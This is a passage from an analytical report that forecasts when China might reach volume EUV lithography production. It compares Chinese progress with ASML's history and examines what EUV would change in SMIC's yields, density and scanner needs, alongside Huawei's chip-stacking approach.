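| EUV, product | 2008 to 2020: 12 | 2025, Shenzhen prototype | 2037 |
| EUV, product | 2006 to 2020: 14 | 2025, Shenzhen prototype | 2039 |
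| DUV, industry | 1988 to 2018: 30 | 2002, SMEE founded | 2032 |
| DUV, industry | 1991 to 2018: 27 | 2011, SMEE's first scanner of the early DUV type | 2038 |
| DUV, product | 2007 to 2015: 8 | 2025, a 28 nm prototype | 2033 |
| DUV, product | 2007 to 2018: 11 | 2025, a 28 nm prototype | 2036 |

In the EUV rows, 1997 is when an industry consortium began commercial development, and 2020 is when TSMC started 5 nm production with ASML's scanners. The 2006 and 2008 dates are for the ASML demonstration tools that the AI Futures Project compares with the Shenzhen prototype.

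The product method is the better guide because it starts from an existing machine. The industry method requires choosing the year a national effort began, and the two candidate years are six years apart. A goal in a 2015 policy document is also a much weaker starting point than the 1997 consortium, which built on research from the 1980s.

Even the product method's range, 2037 to 2039, is too narrow. It reflects only doubt about which ASML tool the prototype resembles and doesn't allow for China working faster or slower than ASML. One case is not enough to estimate how much that pace varies. A forecast for EUV production at 7 nm would come out a year earlier, because Samsung and TSMC first used EUV commercially in 2019, for 7 nm chips.

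If UBS is right that China in 2026 resembles ASML in 2004, and China also takes 15 years to reach volume production, it would get there in 2041. The comparison may overstate China's progress, because ASML's tools could already print and nobody has reported that the Shenzhen machine can.

The 2028 and 2030 dates fit ASML's history well if they refer to working chips. The Albany test chips of 2008 came two years after ASML's demonstration tools. Counting from its 2025 prototype, the Shenzhen team would take three years to produce a first chip in 2028 or five to produce one in 2030, both slower than ASML's pace. On that reading, Reuters' dates are compatible with the AI Futures Project's.

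### The immersion DUV scanners of July 2026

Within weeks of the forecast, news about China's older technology appeared to contradict it. On 27 July 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that a state-backed Shanghai company had begun making immersion DUV scanners, with about five planned for 2026 and roughly 20 for 2027. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Two state-owned shareholders set it up in 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion). It has taken in teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng, the Huawei-linked startup whose prototype the AI Futures Project used for its DUV forecast.

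ASML's shares fell about 10 percent in two days. ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) contrasted the news with the AI Futures Project's forecast, barely a month old, that commercial-scale immersion DUV would arrive in the mid-2030s.

The news does not refute the forecast, which is about scanners making 7 nm chips in large-scale commercial production. Aishengna's machine is initially for 28 nm chips and could later make 7 nm or 5 nm chips through multipatterning, according to Capacity, a telecoms and technology news site. The first machines are for SMIC, CXMT and the contract chipmaker Hua Hong, which will test them on their production lines. Reuters' source said that the scanner needed further testing and was far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan analysts wrote that making a handful of tools is different from making tools fit for high-volume manufacturing, which depends on yield,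 alignment, speed and reliability over thousands of wafer runs.

It is unclear how far the testing has progressed. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines. After the UBS note, Anton Shilov wrote in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* that he doubted the July reports because he had seen no evidence of shipments to chipmakers or of test results. He noted that SMEE reportedly introduced an immersion scanner in 2023, but that no procurement records, component orders or scientific papers have since shown anyone using it.

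Shilov also explains why production starts long after delivery. A chipmaker first spends about a year running engineering wafers through a new scanner, comparing the results with those from its ASML machines and reporting faults to the manufacturer. Qualifying the scanner to print a single layer of a saleable chip takes about another year, and further layers take longer. A fab that received its machine in the summer of 2026 could therefore use it in production from the summer of 2028 at the earliest, probably for 28 nm chips.

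UBS expects China to reach high-volume manufacturing of immersion scanners in two to five years, or 2028 to 2031. Lianhe Zaobao reports this as building the machines on a large scale, which could happen before anyone uses them to make 7 nm chips. The UBS date and the mid-2030s forecast can therefore both be right.

The AI Futures Project had also accounted for much of the July news. It knew that Yuliangsheng was aiming for mass production in 2027 and expected its scanner to resemble ASML's NXT:1950i of 2009. If Aishengna's 2026 machine is already that good, the product method can start from it. ASML took six years to get from the 1950i to a scanner suited to 7 nm, and TSMC's 7 nm production began three years after that. Counting from 2026, those intervals give 2032 and 2035, each one year earlier than the original results. If the machine is only as good as ASML's first immersion scanner,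 which shipped in 2004, the same calculation gives 2037 and 2040. Aishengna has published no speed or alignment figures that would show which comparison is right.

The 2027 plan is uncertain too. Tom's Hardware reports that Japan still supplies many critical components and that late deliveries held 2026 output to about five machines. Capacity reports that most components are Chinese. Both may be true, since a shortage of a few imported parts can hold up a mostly Chinese machine. Even 20 machines would be few compared with the 131 immersion scanners that ASML shipped in 2025, a figure from Sterling's *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*. Analysts at the research and brokerage firm Bernstein estimate that China needs about 220 in 2027 and 2028 together, according to HeadTopics' *ASML und China*.

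The July news weakens one reason for expecting slow progress. The AI Futures Project reported that Chinese chipmakers had little interest in domestic scanners, and cited an executive who said in 2023 that no chipmaker dared to switch one on. Leading chipmakers are now due to receive Aishengna's machines. Since the end of 2025, the Chinese government has also required them to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers.

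In November 2026, SMEE said that chipmakers had processed more than 10 million wafers on its dry scanners, an older type that works without the water film and prints coarser layers. It also said the machines had been operational more than 92 percent of the time. Both figures come from *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*, an article in the state-run Global Times. The wafer total is modest if it counts every pass through a scanner, since a dozen machines running at an assumed 100 wafers an hour would reach it in about a year. Still, it suggests that SMEE has moved beyond chip packaging, where the AI Futures Project thought it made most of its sales.

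Overall, the DUV evidence favours the early end of the 2032–2038 range. It also slightly suggests that China may be moving faster than ASML did. The AI Futures Project matched the 2025 prototype to ASML's 2007 machines, so if a 2026 machine equals the 1950i, China will have made two years of ASML's progress in one.

### Light-source power as evidence

Several Chinese groups have announced power figures for EUV light sources. ASML's current sources produce about 600 watts. Its early production scanners, from 2017, used 125- to 150-watt sources, and 250-watt sources followed in 2018 and 2019, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*.

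Langdao Silex says its October 2026 prototype produces just over 15 watts. ASML measures power where the light enters the scanner's optics, after some has been lost on the way, but Langdao Silex appears to have measured it at the plasma that emits the light. Its other figures support that reading, since a 1,000-watt laser that turns 2 percent of its energy into EUV light would produce 20 watts at the plasma. If so, less than 15 watts would reach the optics, and the scanner would print even fewer wafers than the company's figure implies. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) names long-term stability as the other main obstacle. The company claims more than 100 hours of continuous operation, but outsiders have not been able to check this, and the prototype was not switched on when the company showed it at a trade fair.

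On paper, a 15-watt source is comparable to Western and Japanese sources of the late 2000s and early 2010s, roughly 7 to 11 years before EUV chips went on sale in 2019. Adding that interval to 2026 gives 2033 to 2037, close to the estimate for the whole machine.

A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached around 100 watts with a different method, using a laser-assisted electric discharge to produce the plasma. By power alone, Harbin's source is only a few years behind those in ASML's 2017 scanners, and the light source may not cause the longest delay to a Chinese machine. But reaching 100 watts in a laboratory is much easier than sustaining it for months inside a scanner without coating the mirrors in tin. Another group, led by the former ASML scientist Lin Nan, converts 3.42 percent of its laser's energy into EUV light, while a commercial source needs roughly 5.5 percent.

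A weaker EUV light source can still be useful. EUVIC Optics, a Chinese startup, says its prototype can already inspect chips for defects and help develop resists, according to iXBT's *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026). The company raised about $7 million in November to continue the work. Resist makers need EUV light to test their materials, so machines like this could let them start testing before China has a scanner.

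Such announcements have a poor record as forecasts. In March 2025, social media accounts that follow the chip industry claimed that a Chinese EUV machine would begin trial production in the third quarter of that year and mass manufacturing in 2026. No primary source confirmed the claim.

### What could speed the work up

The AI Futures Project lists reasons why China might beat ASML's pace but does not estimate how many years they could save. Rough estimates, compared with the 12 to 14 years in the product method, help show which reasons could matter most.

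China knows which design works. ASML tried liquid xenon in its light source before turning to tin, and Chinese engineers can skip that step and others like it. Decades of public research also document the route to EUV. This advantage is greatest early in development, and the prototype already reflects part of it. It does little to shorten the long search for faults in a running machine. Two to four years seems a reasonable estimate of the time saved.

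Recruitment and espionage add to that knowledge. People in the Shenzhen project told Reuters that the prototype would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees. Hackers from China have broken into ASML several times. But the product method starts from the prototype these engineers already built, so adding their full contribution would double-count it. Further recruits might save another year.

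State money could remove some of the commercial delays that ASML faced. ASML's suppliers had to decide whether EUV would be profitable before investing in it, and TSMC, Intel and Samsung put money into ASML to keep the work going. China's national chip investment fund has about $48 billion in its third phase, with lithography as a stated target, and Chinese chipmakers might want more than 100 EUV scanners a year. Money can fund several designs at once and spare machines for testing, but it cannot shorten a series of experiments in which each result determines the next. A saving of one or two years seems a fair estimate.

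AI's effect on the timeline is the hardest factor to judge. An EUV scanner runs on millions of lines of code, and coding agents can already help write it. Better simulation could replace some experiments, and automated laboratories could run the rest faster. Engineers would still have to build mirrors, expose wafers and wait for parts to wear out. AI might save no time before 2030 but several years after that, and the AI Futures Project treats it as a large source of uncertainty.

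A different light source might also shorten the work. Researchers at Tsinghua University want to produce EUV light with a particle accelerator 100 to 150 metres around. The project is at an early stage, so it should not affect any forecast yet.

### What could slow the work down

Weak suppliers are China's most serious problem. Zeiss in optics and Trumpf in lasers were world leaders before ASML's EUV work began, while many of their Chinese counterparts grew out of university research groups. ASML's mirrors have up to 100 extremely thin layers of silicon and molybdenum, and Ahn says in The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* that even ASML could not have built its machine without Zeiss. The Shenzhen team used salvaged ASML parts in its prototype, but salvaged parts cannot supply a product line. A delay in any major component would delay the whole scanner,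 so weak suppliers could easily add two to five years.

Resists are less likely to decide the date, because a Chinese fab could start production with Japanese resist as long as the Japanese government allowed the sales. Chinese firms have barely begun work on EUV resists and supply less than 1 percent of the market even for older DUV resists, so relying on Japan would leave China exposed to export controls.

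China's chipmakers may slow the scanner's development. ASML worked closely with TSMC, which had revenue of $122 billion in 2025, while SMIC had $8 billion in 2024. SMIC's engineers also have less experience at the leading edge and get poor yields on their most advanced process. When a wafer fails, they may struggle to tell whether the scanner or another step caused the fault. Export controls on deposition, etching and measuring tools make it harder to build a 5 nm line for testing the scanner. These problems could add one to three years.

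SMIC has a stronger reason to persevere with a Chinese EUV scanner than with a Chinese DUV one. It owns many ASML immersion DUV machines that work better than any Chinese equivalent, but it has no other EUV scanner to use instead of a domestic one.

The allowances for faster progress add up to four to ten years, probably near the lower end because the factors overlap. Those for slower progress add up to three to eight years. The two roughly cancel out, so the base-rate estimate of 2037 to 2039 holds, though it may be a year or two too late.

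### Volume production by 2030

To begin volume production in 2030, China would have to get from prototype to factory in five years, 2.4 to 2.8 times as fast as ASML did. The table below gives the dates when volume production would begin at different speeds. The first column of dates counts from the 2025 prototype and is based on the 12 to 14 years ASML took. The other two assume that the prototype makes its first working chip in 2028 or 2030, and count from there based on the 12 years between the Albany test chips and TSMC's 5 nm production.

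| China's speed relative to ASML's | From the 2025 prototype | From a first chip in 2028 | From a first chip in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 2037–2039 | 2040 | 2042 |
| 1.5 times | 2033–2034 | 2036 | 2038 |
| Twice | 2031–2032 | 2034 | 2036 |
| Three times | 2029–2030 | 2032 | 2034 |

Meeting the government's 2028 target would therefore not bring volume production by 2030, even at three times ASML's speed. The early 2030s dates in the first column also depend on the prototype making test chips about now. At ASML's pace it would do so by early 2027, and at twice that pace it would have done so already. The project is secret and may have printed wafers that nobody has reported. But Tom's Hardware wrote in August 2026 that the machine had yet to expose a wafer, and The Tribune reported in October that it was generating EUV light but had still not produced a working chip. Each further year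 without a working chip moves the dates in the first column back by about a year.

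## What would EUV change in SMIC's process?

With an EUV scanner reliable enough for production, SMIC would at first gain mainly in yield, speed and cost, on chips about as dense as those it can already make. Much denser chips would take several more years, because SMIC would have to develop new processes around the scanner.

### One wiring layer, with and without EUV

SMIC's best process in volume production goes by the name N+3, and Huawei uses it for the Kirin 9030 phone chip. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, cut open one of these chips and found wires only 32.5 nm apart, centre to centre, in the lowest wiring layer. Their measurements fit quadruple patterning, which takes roughly these steps with immersion DUV:

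1. The fab deposits several temporary films on the wafer, coats them with resist and prints lines about 130 nm apart.
2. It etches the lines into the top film, coats their sides and strips the lines away. The remaining walls stand 65 nm apart.
3. It repeats the coating, etching and stripping on the film below, which leaves walls 32.5 nm apart.
4. It prints at least one more pattern, with its own mask and etch, to cut the lines wherever a wire has to end.
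5. It etches the finished pattern into the insulator and fills the trenches with metal.

An EUV scanner would print the wires, including their ends, in a single exposure, and the fab would then go straight to the final etch and metal deposition. Nobody outside SMIC has published a count of the steps this would save. As a rough guide to scale, in Intel's work on its coming 1.4 nm-class process, one exposure on a newer EUV scanner with a higher NA replaced three ordinary EUV exposures and more than 40 process steps in total, according to SemiAnalysis.

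The Rayleigh criterion shows which layers need quadruple patterning. In double patterning, the scanner prints lines at twice the final spacing. This works only if k₁ at that spacing is above its minimum of 0.25, and values just above the minimum are difficult. The table below gives k₁, calculated from the spacings that Ahmad and Wagner measured on N+3 and estimated for its successor, N+4.

| Wiring layer | Spacing | k₁, immersion DUV with double patterning | k₁, one EUV exposure |
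|---|---|---|---|
| N+3, lowest | 32.5 nm | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| N+3, second | 38 nm | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| N+3, third | 40 nm | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| N+4, second (estimate) | 36 nm | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| N+4, third (estimate) | 35 nm | 0.24 | 0.43 |

On N+3, only the lowest of these layers falls below the limit. On N+4, the next two would reach it as well, and Ahmad and Wagner expect both to need quadruple patterning. A standard EUV scanner could print each of the five layers in one exposure. But China's first scanner might have weaker optics. If its NA were 0.25 instead of ASML's 0.33, the lowest layer of N+3 would need a k₁ of 0.30, which is possible but much harder.

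EUV would also leave fewer chances for error. The walls in quadruple patterning line up automatically, but their spacing depends on how evenly the fab deposits and etches each film. In the Kirin 9030, the wires of the lowest layer alternate between 21.5 and 24 nm in width. The scanner has to align the cuts itself, to within a few nanometres. Suppose, for illustration, that each exposure on a chip's dozen critical layers had a 1 percent chance of ruining the chip. Then 70 percent of chips would survive with three exposures per layer, compared with 89 percent with one.

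EUV would modestly reduce the cost of each wafer. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) estimated in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that making 5 nm chips without EUV raises lithography costs by 55 to 60 percent. Lithography is only about 30 percent of the cost of processing a 5 nm wafer, so the whole wafer costs nearly 20 percent more. The American Enterprise Institute report gives a larger difference, with SMIC's 5 nm process 40 to 50 percent more expensive than TSMC's.

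Yield matters more than patterning cost. If extra patterning makes a wafer cost 20 percent more and half as many of its chips work, each working chip costs 2.4 times as much. Removing the extra patterning cost alone would reduce that only to twice as much. With a slow scanner, one EUV exposure could even cost more than the DUV passes it replaces.

### SMIC's density, yield and speed

Ahmad and Wagner put the transistor density of SMIC's N+3 at 113.4 million transistors per square millimeter (MTr/mm²), slightly above the 107.7 of TSMC's N6, an improved version of its 7 nm process. Epoch AI expects about 137 from N+4 and gives about 224 for N3P, the 3 nm-class TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. These figures are for a process's densest standard logic circuits, and whole chips have lower average densities. Nvidia's H100, for example, averages 98 MTr/mm² on a 5 nm-class process rated at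 around 138.

Reports describe SMIC's N+3 process as either 7 nm-class or 5 nm-class. In 2023, Patel and colleagues expected it to be a 5 nm process with more than 130 MTr/mm², and some reports still use that label. Measurements of finished chips suggest that it is a 7 nm process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes it as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm-class process that falls well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm. SMIC has published no roadmap that settles the question, but N+3's density is close to that of TSMC's N6, which makes it a late 7 nm process by TSMC's standards.

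Similar density does not guarantee similar performance. Apple's low-power phone core does 20 percent more integer work on 1 watt than the fastest core in Huawei's Kirin 9030 does on 4.5 watts. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the difference partly to Apple's newer TSMC process and partly to Huawei's core designs, which EUV would not improve.

Yield estimates are less reliable than density measurements. According to Hindustan Times, industry insiders think about 40 percent of the advanced chips China makes with older scanners work, compared with the usual 80 percent. Without a chip size, that figure is hard to use. In *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*, Lapedus quotes the consultant Sam Wang's yield estimates for three Huawei chips, a phone processor and two AI accelerators. They range from 46 down to 25 percent on a 7 nm-class process and from 36 down to 15 percent on a 5 nm-class one.

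Counting both wafer production and packaging, SMIC needs about eight months to make a chip and TSMC four to five. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites JP Morgan's estimate that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from blank wafer to packaged chip. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* splits this into six months for the wafer and two for packaging and assembly. TSMC takes 90 to 100 days for the wafer and another 30 to 60 for advanced packaging. The usual comparison of eight months at SMIC with three at TSMC leaves out TSMC's packaging time.

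SMIC's slow production also slows its learning. A fab that waits six months for finished wafers after changing a recipe gets two rounds of results a year, while TSMC gets nearly four. Fabs can move test wafers ahead of the queue, so the difference in learning speed is probably smaller, but each extra patterning step widens it.

The lack of EUV explains only part of these gaps. TSMC's original 7 nm process used no EUV either, and it took far less than six months per wafer. Patel and colleagues note that TSMC expanded it to more than 100,000 wafers a month at very high yields, using a type of immersion scanner that China could still import in 2023. 3DTested suggests that SMIC may have fewer good scanners than TSMC, or slower and less automated fabs. An EUV scanner would not fix either problem. It would help most on N+4 and later processes, which have more quadruple-patterned layers.

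### Yield and die size

The simplest yield formula assumes that defects land at random and that a single one ruins a chip:

Y = exp(−D × A)

Here Y is the share of dies that work, D is the number of defects per square centimetre, and A is the die area in square centimetres. In Epoch AI's example, the 137 mm² phone chip has a 70 percent yield, so D is −ln(0.70) / 1.37, or about 0.26. The 12 percent yield for an 800 mm² die is then exp(−0.26 × 8).

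The next table shows what a lower defect density would do. The middle column is for a die about the size Huawei uses in the Ascend 950.

| Defects per cm² | 137 mm² | 400 mm² | 800 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 (Epoch AI's example) | 70% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.13 (half as many) | 84% | 59% | 35% |
| 0.07 (about TSMC's level in 2023) | 91% | 76% | 57% |

Halving the defect density would raise the output of working phone chips by a fifth but nearly triple that of 800 mm² dies, so AI accelerators have far more to gain from a cleaner process than phones do. The TSMC figure comes from Patel and colleagues, who reported a rumoured defect density of 0.14 for SMIC's older N+2 process and about half that for TSMC's 5 nm and 6 nm processes. If the rumour was right, N+2's defect density in 2023 was already about what the middle row of the table assumes.

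The formula probably underestimates yields for large dies. If Wang's phone processor, with a 46 percent yield, is the same size as Epoch AI's, the formula gives a yield of only about 2 percent for a 665 mm² die, the size Huawei used in the Ascend 910C. Wang estimates 25 percent for the large accelerator. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies undamaged than random scatter would. Designers also add spare cores, so a die with a defect in one core may still be good enough to sell.

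It is uncertain how much EUV would lower SMIC's defect density. The best evidence is TSMC's move from 7 nm to 6 nm, when it replaced some DUV passes with EUV. TSMC says defect density stayed similar and the same chip design had a higher yield because it needed fewer masks. That suggests a moderate yield gain for a fab that had already mastered multipatterning. SMIC has lower yields and tighter wiring than TSMC had at 7 nm, so it may have more to gain, but it would also have to learn to use EUV.

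EUV would raise yields in a second way once SMIC could use it to make denser chips, because a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. A 400 mm² Ascend die at N+3's density would shrink to about 200 mm² at N3P's. A wafer would hold twice as many of them, and at 0.26 defects per square centimetre, 59 percent would work instead of 35 percent. The fab would get more than three times as many working dies from each wafer. This overstates the gain somewhat, since on-chip memory shrinks less than logic and a new process usually starts with more defects than an old one. SMIC would have to reach a 3 nm-class process to get this gain.

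### From a first scanner to a 3 nm accelerator

SMIC could start by using EUV for a few layers of a process it already runs. TSMC did this with its 6 nm process, keeping the design rules compatible with 7 nm so that customers could reuse their chip designs. Huawei has experience with such a change. It was the only customer for the 7 nm process in which TSMC first used EUV and one of the first customers for TSMC's 5 nm process, but it lost access to both in 2020.

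The next step would be a 5 nm-class process designed around EUV. TSMC's version has a density of about 138 MTr/mm², almost the same as SMIC expects from N+4 without EUV, if outside estimates are right. EUV would therefore add little density at this stage, though it should make the chips cheaper and easier to produce. Only the following step, a 3 nm-class process at about 224 MTr/mm², would take SMIC clearly beyond what analysts expect from immersion DUV.

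Each step also depends on equipment and materials other than the scanner:

- **Masks.** EUV masks are mirrors, and a flaw buried in the mirror's layers can print on every chip. A thin film called a pellicle keeps dust off the mask. AnandTech's *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success* reports that TSMC had to make its pellicles last four times longer and cut their defects by a factor of 80.
- **Resists.** Each resist needs tuning to the scanner's light dose. By adjusting the two together, TSMC doubled the number of wafers each EUV scanner processed per day between 2019 and 2024.
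- **Etching and deposition.** EUV resist is thin, so the etching machines have to cut through the layer underneath before they wear the resist away. EUV reduces the number of etching and deposition steps but makes some of the remaining ones harder.
- **Inspection.** The fab has to find flaws a few nanometres wide, on wafers and on masks, to learn which step caused them.
- **Design software.** Huawei cannot use the leading American chip design tools, and its N+3 chips show that Chinese software can handle a 7 nm-class process. Ahmad and Wagner found only one library of standard circuits in the Kirin 9030, where TSMC's comparable process offers two. A new process needs new libraries and new models of how its transistors behave.

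Foreign companies lead in most of these areas, so export controls could delay SMIC even after it had a scanner.

TSMC and Nvidia took seven years to get from the first chips with EUV layers to Rubin, Nvidia's first 3 nm-class accelerator. The table below applies the same intervals to SMIC, under two interpretations of "a Chinese scanner in 2030".

| Milestone | TSMC and Nvidia | SMIC, if it sells chips with EUV layers in 2030 | SMIC, if its first production scanner arrives in 2030 |
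|---|---|---|---|
| First production scanners | 2017 | 2028 | 2030 |
| First products with EUV layers | 2019 | 2030 | 2032 |
| 5 nm-class production | 2020 | 2031 | 2033 |
| 5 nm-class accelerator | 2022 | 2033 | 2035 |
| 3 nm-class production | 2022 | 2033 | 2035 |
| 3 nm-class accelerator | 2026 | 2037 | 2039 |

Huawei might adopt a 3 nm-class process faster than Nvidia did. If it took only two years, the gap between TSMC's 5 nm launch and the H100, a 3 nm-class Ascend could appear in 2035 or 2037. SMIC is less likely to match TSMC, which moved from its first EUV products to 5 nm in one year. TSMC had been developing both processes in parallel for years, with several scanners to experiment on. A fab with one or two Chinese machines would have to do more of the work in sequence.

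Even if a scanner arrived in 2030, China would therefore get 3 nm-class accelerators only in the second half of the 2030s. TSMC plans 1.6 nm-class production by 2028 and 1.4 nm-class by 2029. If Chinese EUV production at 5 nm begins between 2037 and 2039, as ASML's history suggests, a 3 nm-class Ascend would arrive in the 2040s, assuming the same intervals.

### More density without EUV

SMIC could first continue with multipatterning. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that N+4 could reach 137.8 MTr/mm² if SMIC made its standard circuits shorter and packed their transistors closer together. A further process, N+5, could reach about 164 MTr/mm² if SMIC also moved the power wiring to the back of the wafer. That would make room on the front and let SMIC relax some of the finest spacings, but would require new steps such as thinning the wafer and aligning patterns from behind. Ahmad and Wagner consider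 each change plausible on its own, but expect the combination to be slow, expensive and hard to control.

Bernstein analyst David Dai is more pessimistic, and told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their chips any further with the tools they have. TSMC's research offers some support for the more optimistic view. *Application-Specific Lithography* (Chen, 2024) notes that TSMC presented two layouts for its 5 nm standard circuits in 2019, one for DUV and one for EUV. The DUV layout was more compact, at 5.5 wiring tracks high instead of 6, but TSMC chose EUV for production. The harder question for N+4 is whether SMIC can print such layouts at a tolerable yield.

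Improvements in other steps can also replace some exposures. The chip industry site SemiWiki describes a method that uses angled ion beams to bring the ends of neighbouring features closer together after printing, which can cut three lithography steps to one.

Huawei is relying on a different method for the longer term. Its LogicFolding technique splits each block of logic across two dies and bonds them face to face, joining their copper pads directly. Signals can then travel a short vertical distance between the dies instead of along a long wire across the chip. The transistors stay the same size, but more of them fit above each square millimetre of the package.

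The Kirin 9050 Pro, which Huawei launched in October 2026 in its Mate 90 phones, is the first chip to use LogicFolding. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* reports that the Chinese video channel Geekerwan took the chip apart and found a computing die bonded to a second die that holds cache and input/output circuits. The computing die appears to be made on N+3 and the second die on the older N+2. Most major blocks span both dies. About 80,000 vertical connections carry power and signals through the lower die, and the space around them takes up about 8 percent of that die's usable area.

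According to TrendForce, Huawei says LogicFolding raises density by 55 percent and cuts power by 41 percent at equal performance, without changing the process. Huawei says a similar gain from ordinary shrinking would take about three years. Huawei (2026) expects its high-end chips to reach the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031.

Huawei calculates that target by dividing the number of transistors in all the layers by the area of one layer, so stacking raises the figure without making any layer denser. Huawei's numbers are also more than a third higher than Ahmad and Wagner's for the same chips. The table uses Ahmad and Wagner's method throughout.

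| Process or chip | Layers of logic | Density (MTr/mm²) | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+3 | 1 | 113 | In production |
| SMIC N+4 | 1 | 138 | Probably 2028 |
| SMIC N+5 | 1 | 164 | No firm date |
| Huawei phone chips with LogicFolding | 2 | 215 | 2030 |
| Huawei phone chips with LogicFolding | Not stated | 295 | 2031 |
| TSMC N3P | 1 | 224 | In production |

Ahmad and Wagner think the jump in 2031 implies a third layer, some use of EUV, or much tighter DUV patterning. Epoch AI adds that Huawei might fold more of each chip or use denser circuit layouts. The explanations other than EUV are more plausible because Chinese EUV production by 2031 is unlikely. Western firms can also stack dies. AMD's 2026 MI450X accelerator, which puts a 2 nm die on a 3 nm one, already reaches about 460 MTr/mm² by Huawei's counting method.

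Stacking is harder for AI accelerators than for phone chips. Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until the Ascend 990 in 2030, after several generations of phone chips. A phone chip uses perhaps 10 watts, while an accelerator uses hundreds, and the heat from one layer has to escape through or around the other. Yield also falls if the fab bonds whole wafers together, because it cannot pick out the good dies first and both dies in a stack have to work. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, about half the stacks of two phone dies would work, compared with 12 percent of stacks of two 400 mm² dies and under 2 percent of stacks of two 800 mm² dies. Bonding failures would lower all three figures.

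### Would EUV replace stacking?

EUV would mainly replace multipatterning, and only on the finest layers. Immersion DUV would still print most of the others, as it does at TSMC. If SMIC had a good EUV scanner, it would have little reason to keep developing N+4 or N+5 with quadruple patterning. Work on those processes would still be useful, because a first EUV process could keep many of their transistor designs and wiring layouts.

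Stacking puts more computing power into one package, but it does not get more transistors out of a wafer. A chip folded across two dies uses as much silicon as a flat chip with the same number of transistors, plus the area lost to vertical connections. According to The Indian Express's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones* (2026), LogicFolding needs more wafers when Huawei's phone and Ascend chips already compete for SMIC's capacity. If wafers become the main limit on Ascend output, as they could once Chinese memory supply improves, folding could make each chip faster while reducing the number of chips Huawei can make. Denser printing would ease the limits on both chip performance and output.

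Stacking memory on top of an accelerator's logic die would make more room for connections between the two, which EUV cannot do. Accelerators normally exchange data with memory along the edges of the logic die, so doubling the length of each side quadruples the room for computing but only doubles the room for memory connections. Memory bonded directly on top could connect across the whole face of the die. Finer transistors alone would worsen the imbalance, because they add computing power without lengthening the edges.

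The two methods would also reinforce each other. If EUV halved SMIC's defect density, the yield of a stack of two 400 mm² dies would rise from 12 to 35 percent. Nvidia and TSMC already plan to combine the methods, and the 2028 Feynman accelerator is expected to stack dies made on a 1.6 nm-class process. Shortly before the Mate 90 launch, Huawei's Richard Yu called EUV "valuable" and said Huawei would use LogicFolding in more phones.

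A Chinese fab with only a few EUV scanners would have an extra reason to combine newer and older processes in one chip. The Kirin 9050 Pro already appears to do this. An Ascend chip could do the same, with EUV for the computing die and immersion DUV for a second die holding cache and input and output circuits, which gain less from finer printing.

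## How many scanners would China need?

Thirty mediocre EUV scanners could print the logic dies for millions of AI accelerators a year. China's memory makers can't make enough HBM for nearly that many today, so the number of scanners would probably not be the first limit on Huawei's output. The estimate depends heavily on how many hours the scanners run and how many of the dies work. The calculation below lists every input so readers can substitute their own.

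### From scanners to wafers

A wafer goes back to the EUV scanner once for each layer that needs EUV, so the number of finished wafers one scanner can support is

wafers per month = wafers per hour × hours per month × uptime ÷ EUV exposures per wafer

Uptime is the share of hours in which the machine is fit to work, and a 30-day month has 720 hours. ASML rates the NXE:3600D, its main EUV model from 2021, at 160 wafers an hour. SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, counts about 70 lithography layers on a 3 nm wafer, 20 of them EUV. With 85 percent uptime, that gives

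160 × 720 × 0.85 ÷ 20 ≈ 4,900 wafers per month

A first-generation Chinese scanner would be slower and break down more often. Suppose it prints 60 wafers an hour, works half the time and serves a 5 nm-class process with 15 EUV layers:

60 × 720 × 0.50 ÷ 15 ≈ 1,400 wafers per month

All three inputs are assumptions, and the speed is already ambitious. At ASML's ratio of power to speed, 60 wafers an hour would take about 120 watts of EUV light, eight times the output of Langdao Silex's prototype source.

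### What scanners achieve in practice

A scanner's rated speed is a poor guide to its output, partly because the speed depends on how much light each layer needs. ASML advertised its NXE:3400C at 170 wafers an hour. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), a set of ASML conference slides, lists the same machine at 135 because its figure is for a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre instead of 20. Scanners are also idle when no wafers are ready, during maintenance and while engineers adjust the process.

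The 4,900-wafer figure assumes about 3,260 exposures a day. According to Maas and colleagues, the best single day any customer had managed by mid-2023 was just over 3,000 exposures, and the best week averaged just over 2,900 a day. No factory would keep up a record pace all year. Patel assumes 75 wafers an hour and 90 percent uptime, which halves the estimate to about 2,400 wafers a month.

Fleet averages are lower still. Customers had exposed 59 million wafers on ASML's EUV scanners by the end of 2021 and 111 million by the end of 2022, apparently with each pass counted separately. ASML had shipped about 150 of the machines by the middle of 2022. The average was therefore roughly 345,000 exposures per machine that year, and only 51 machines passed half a million.

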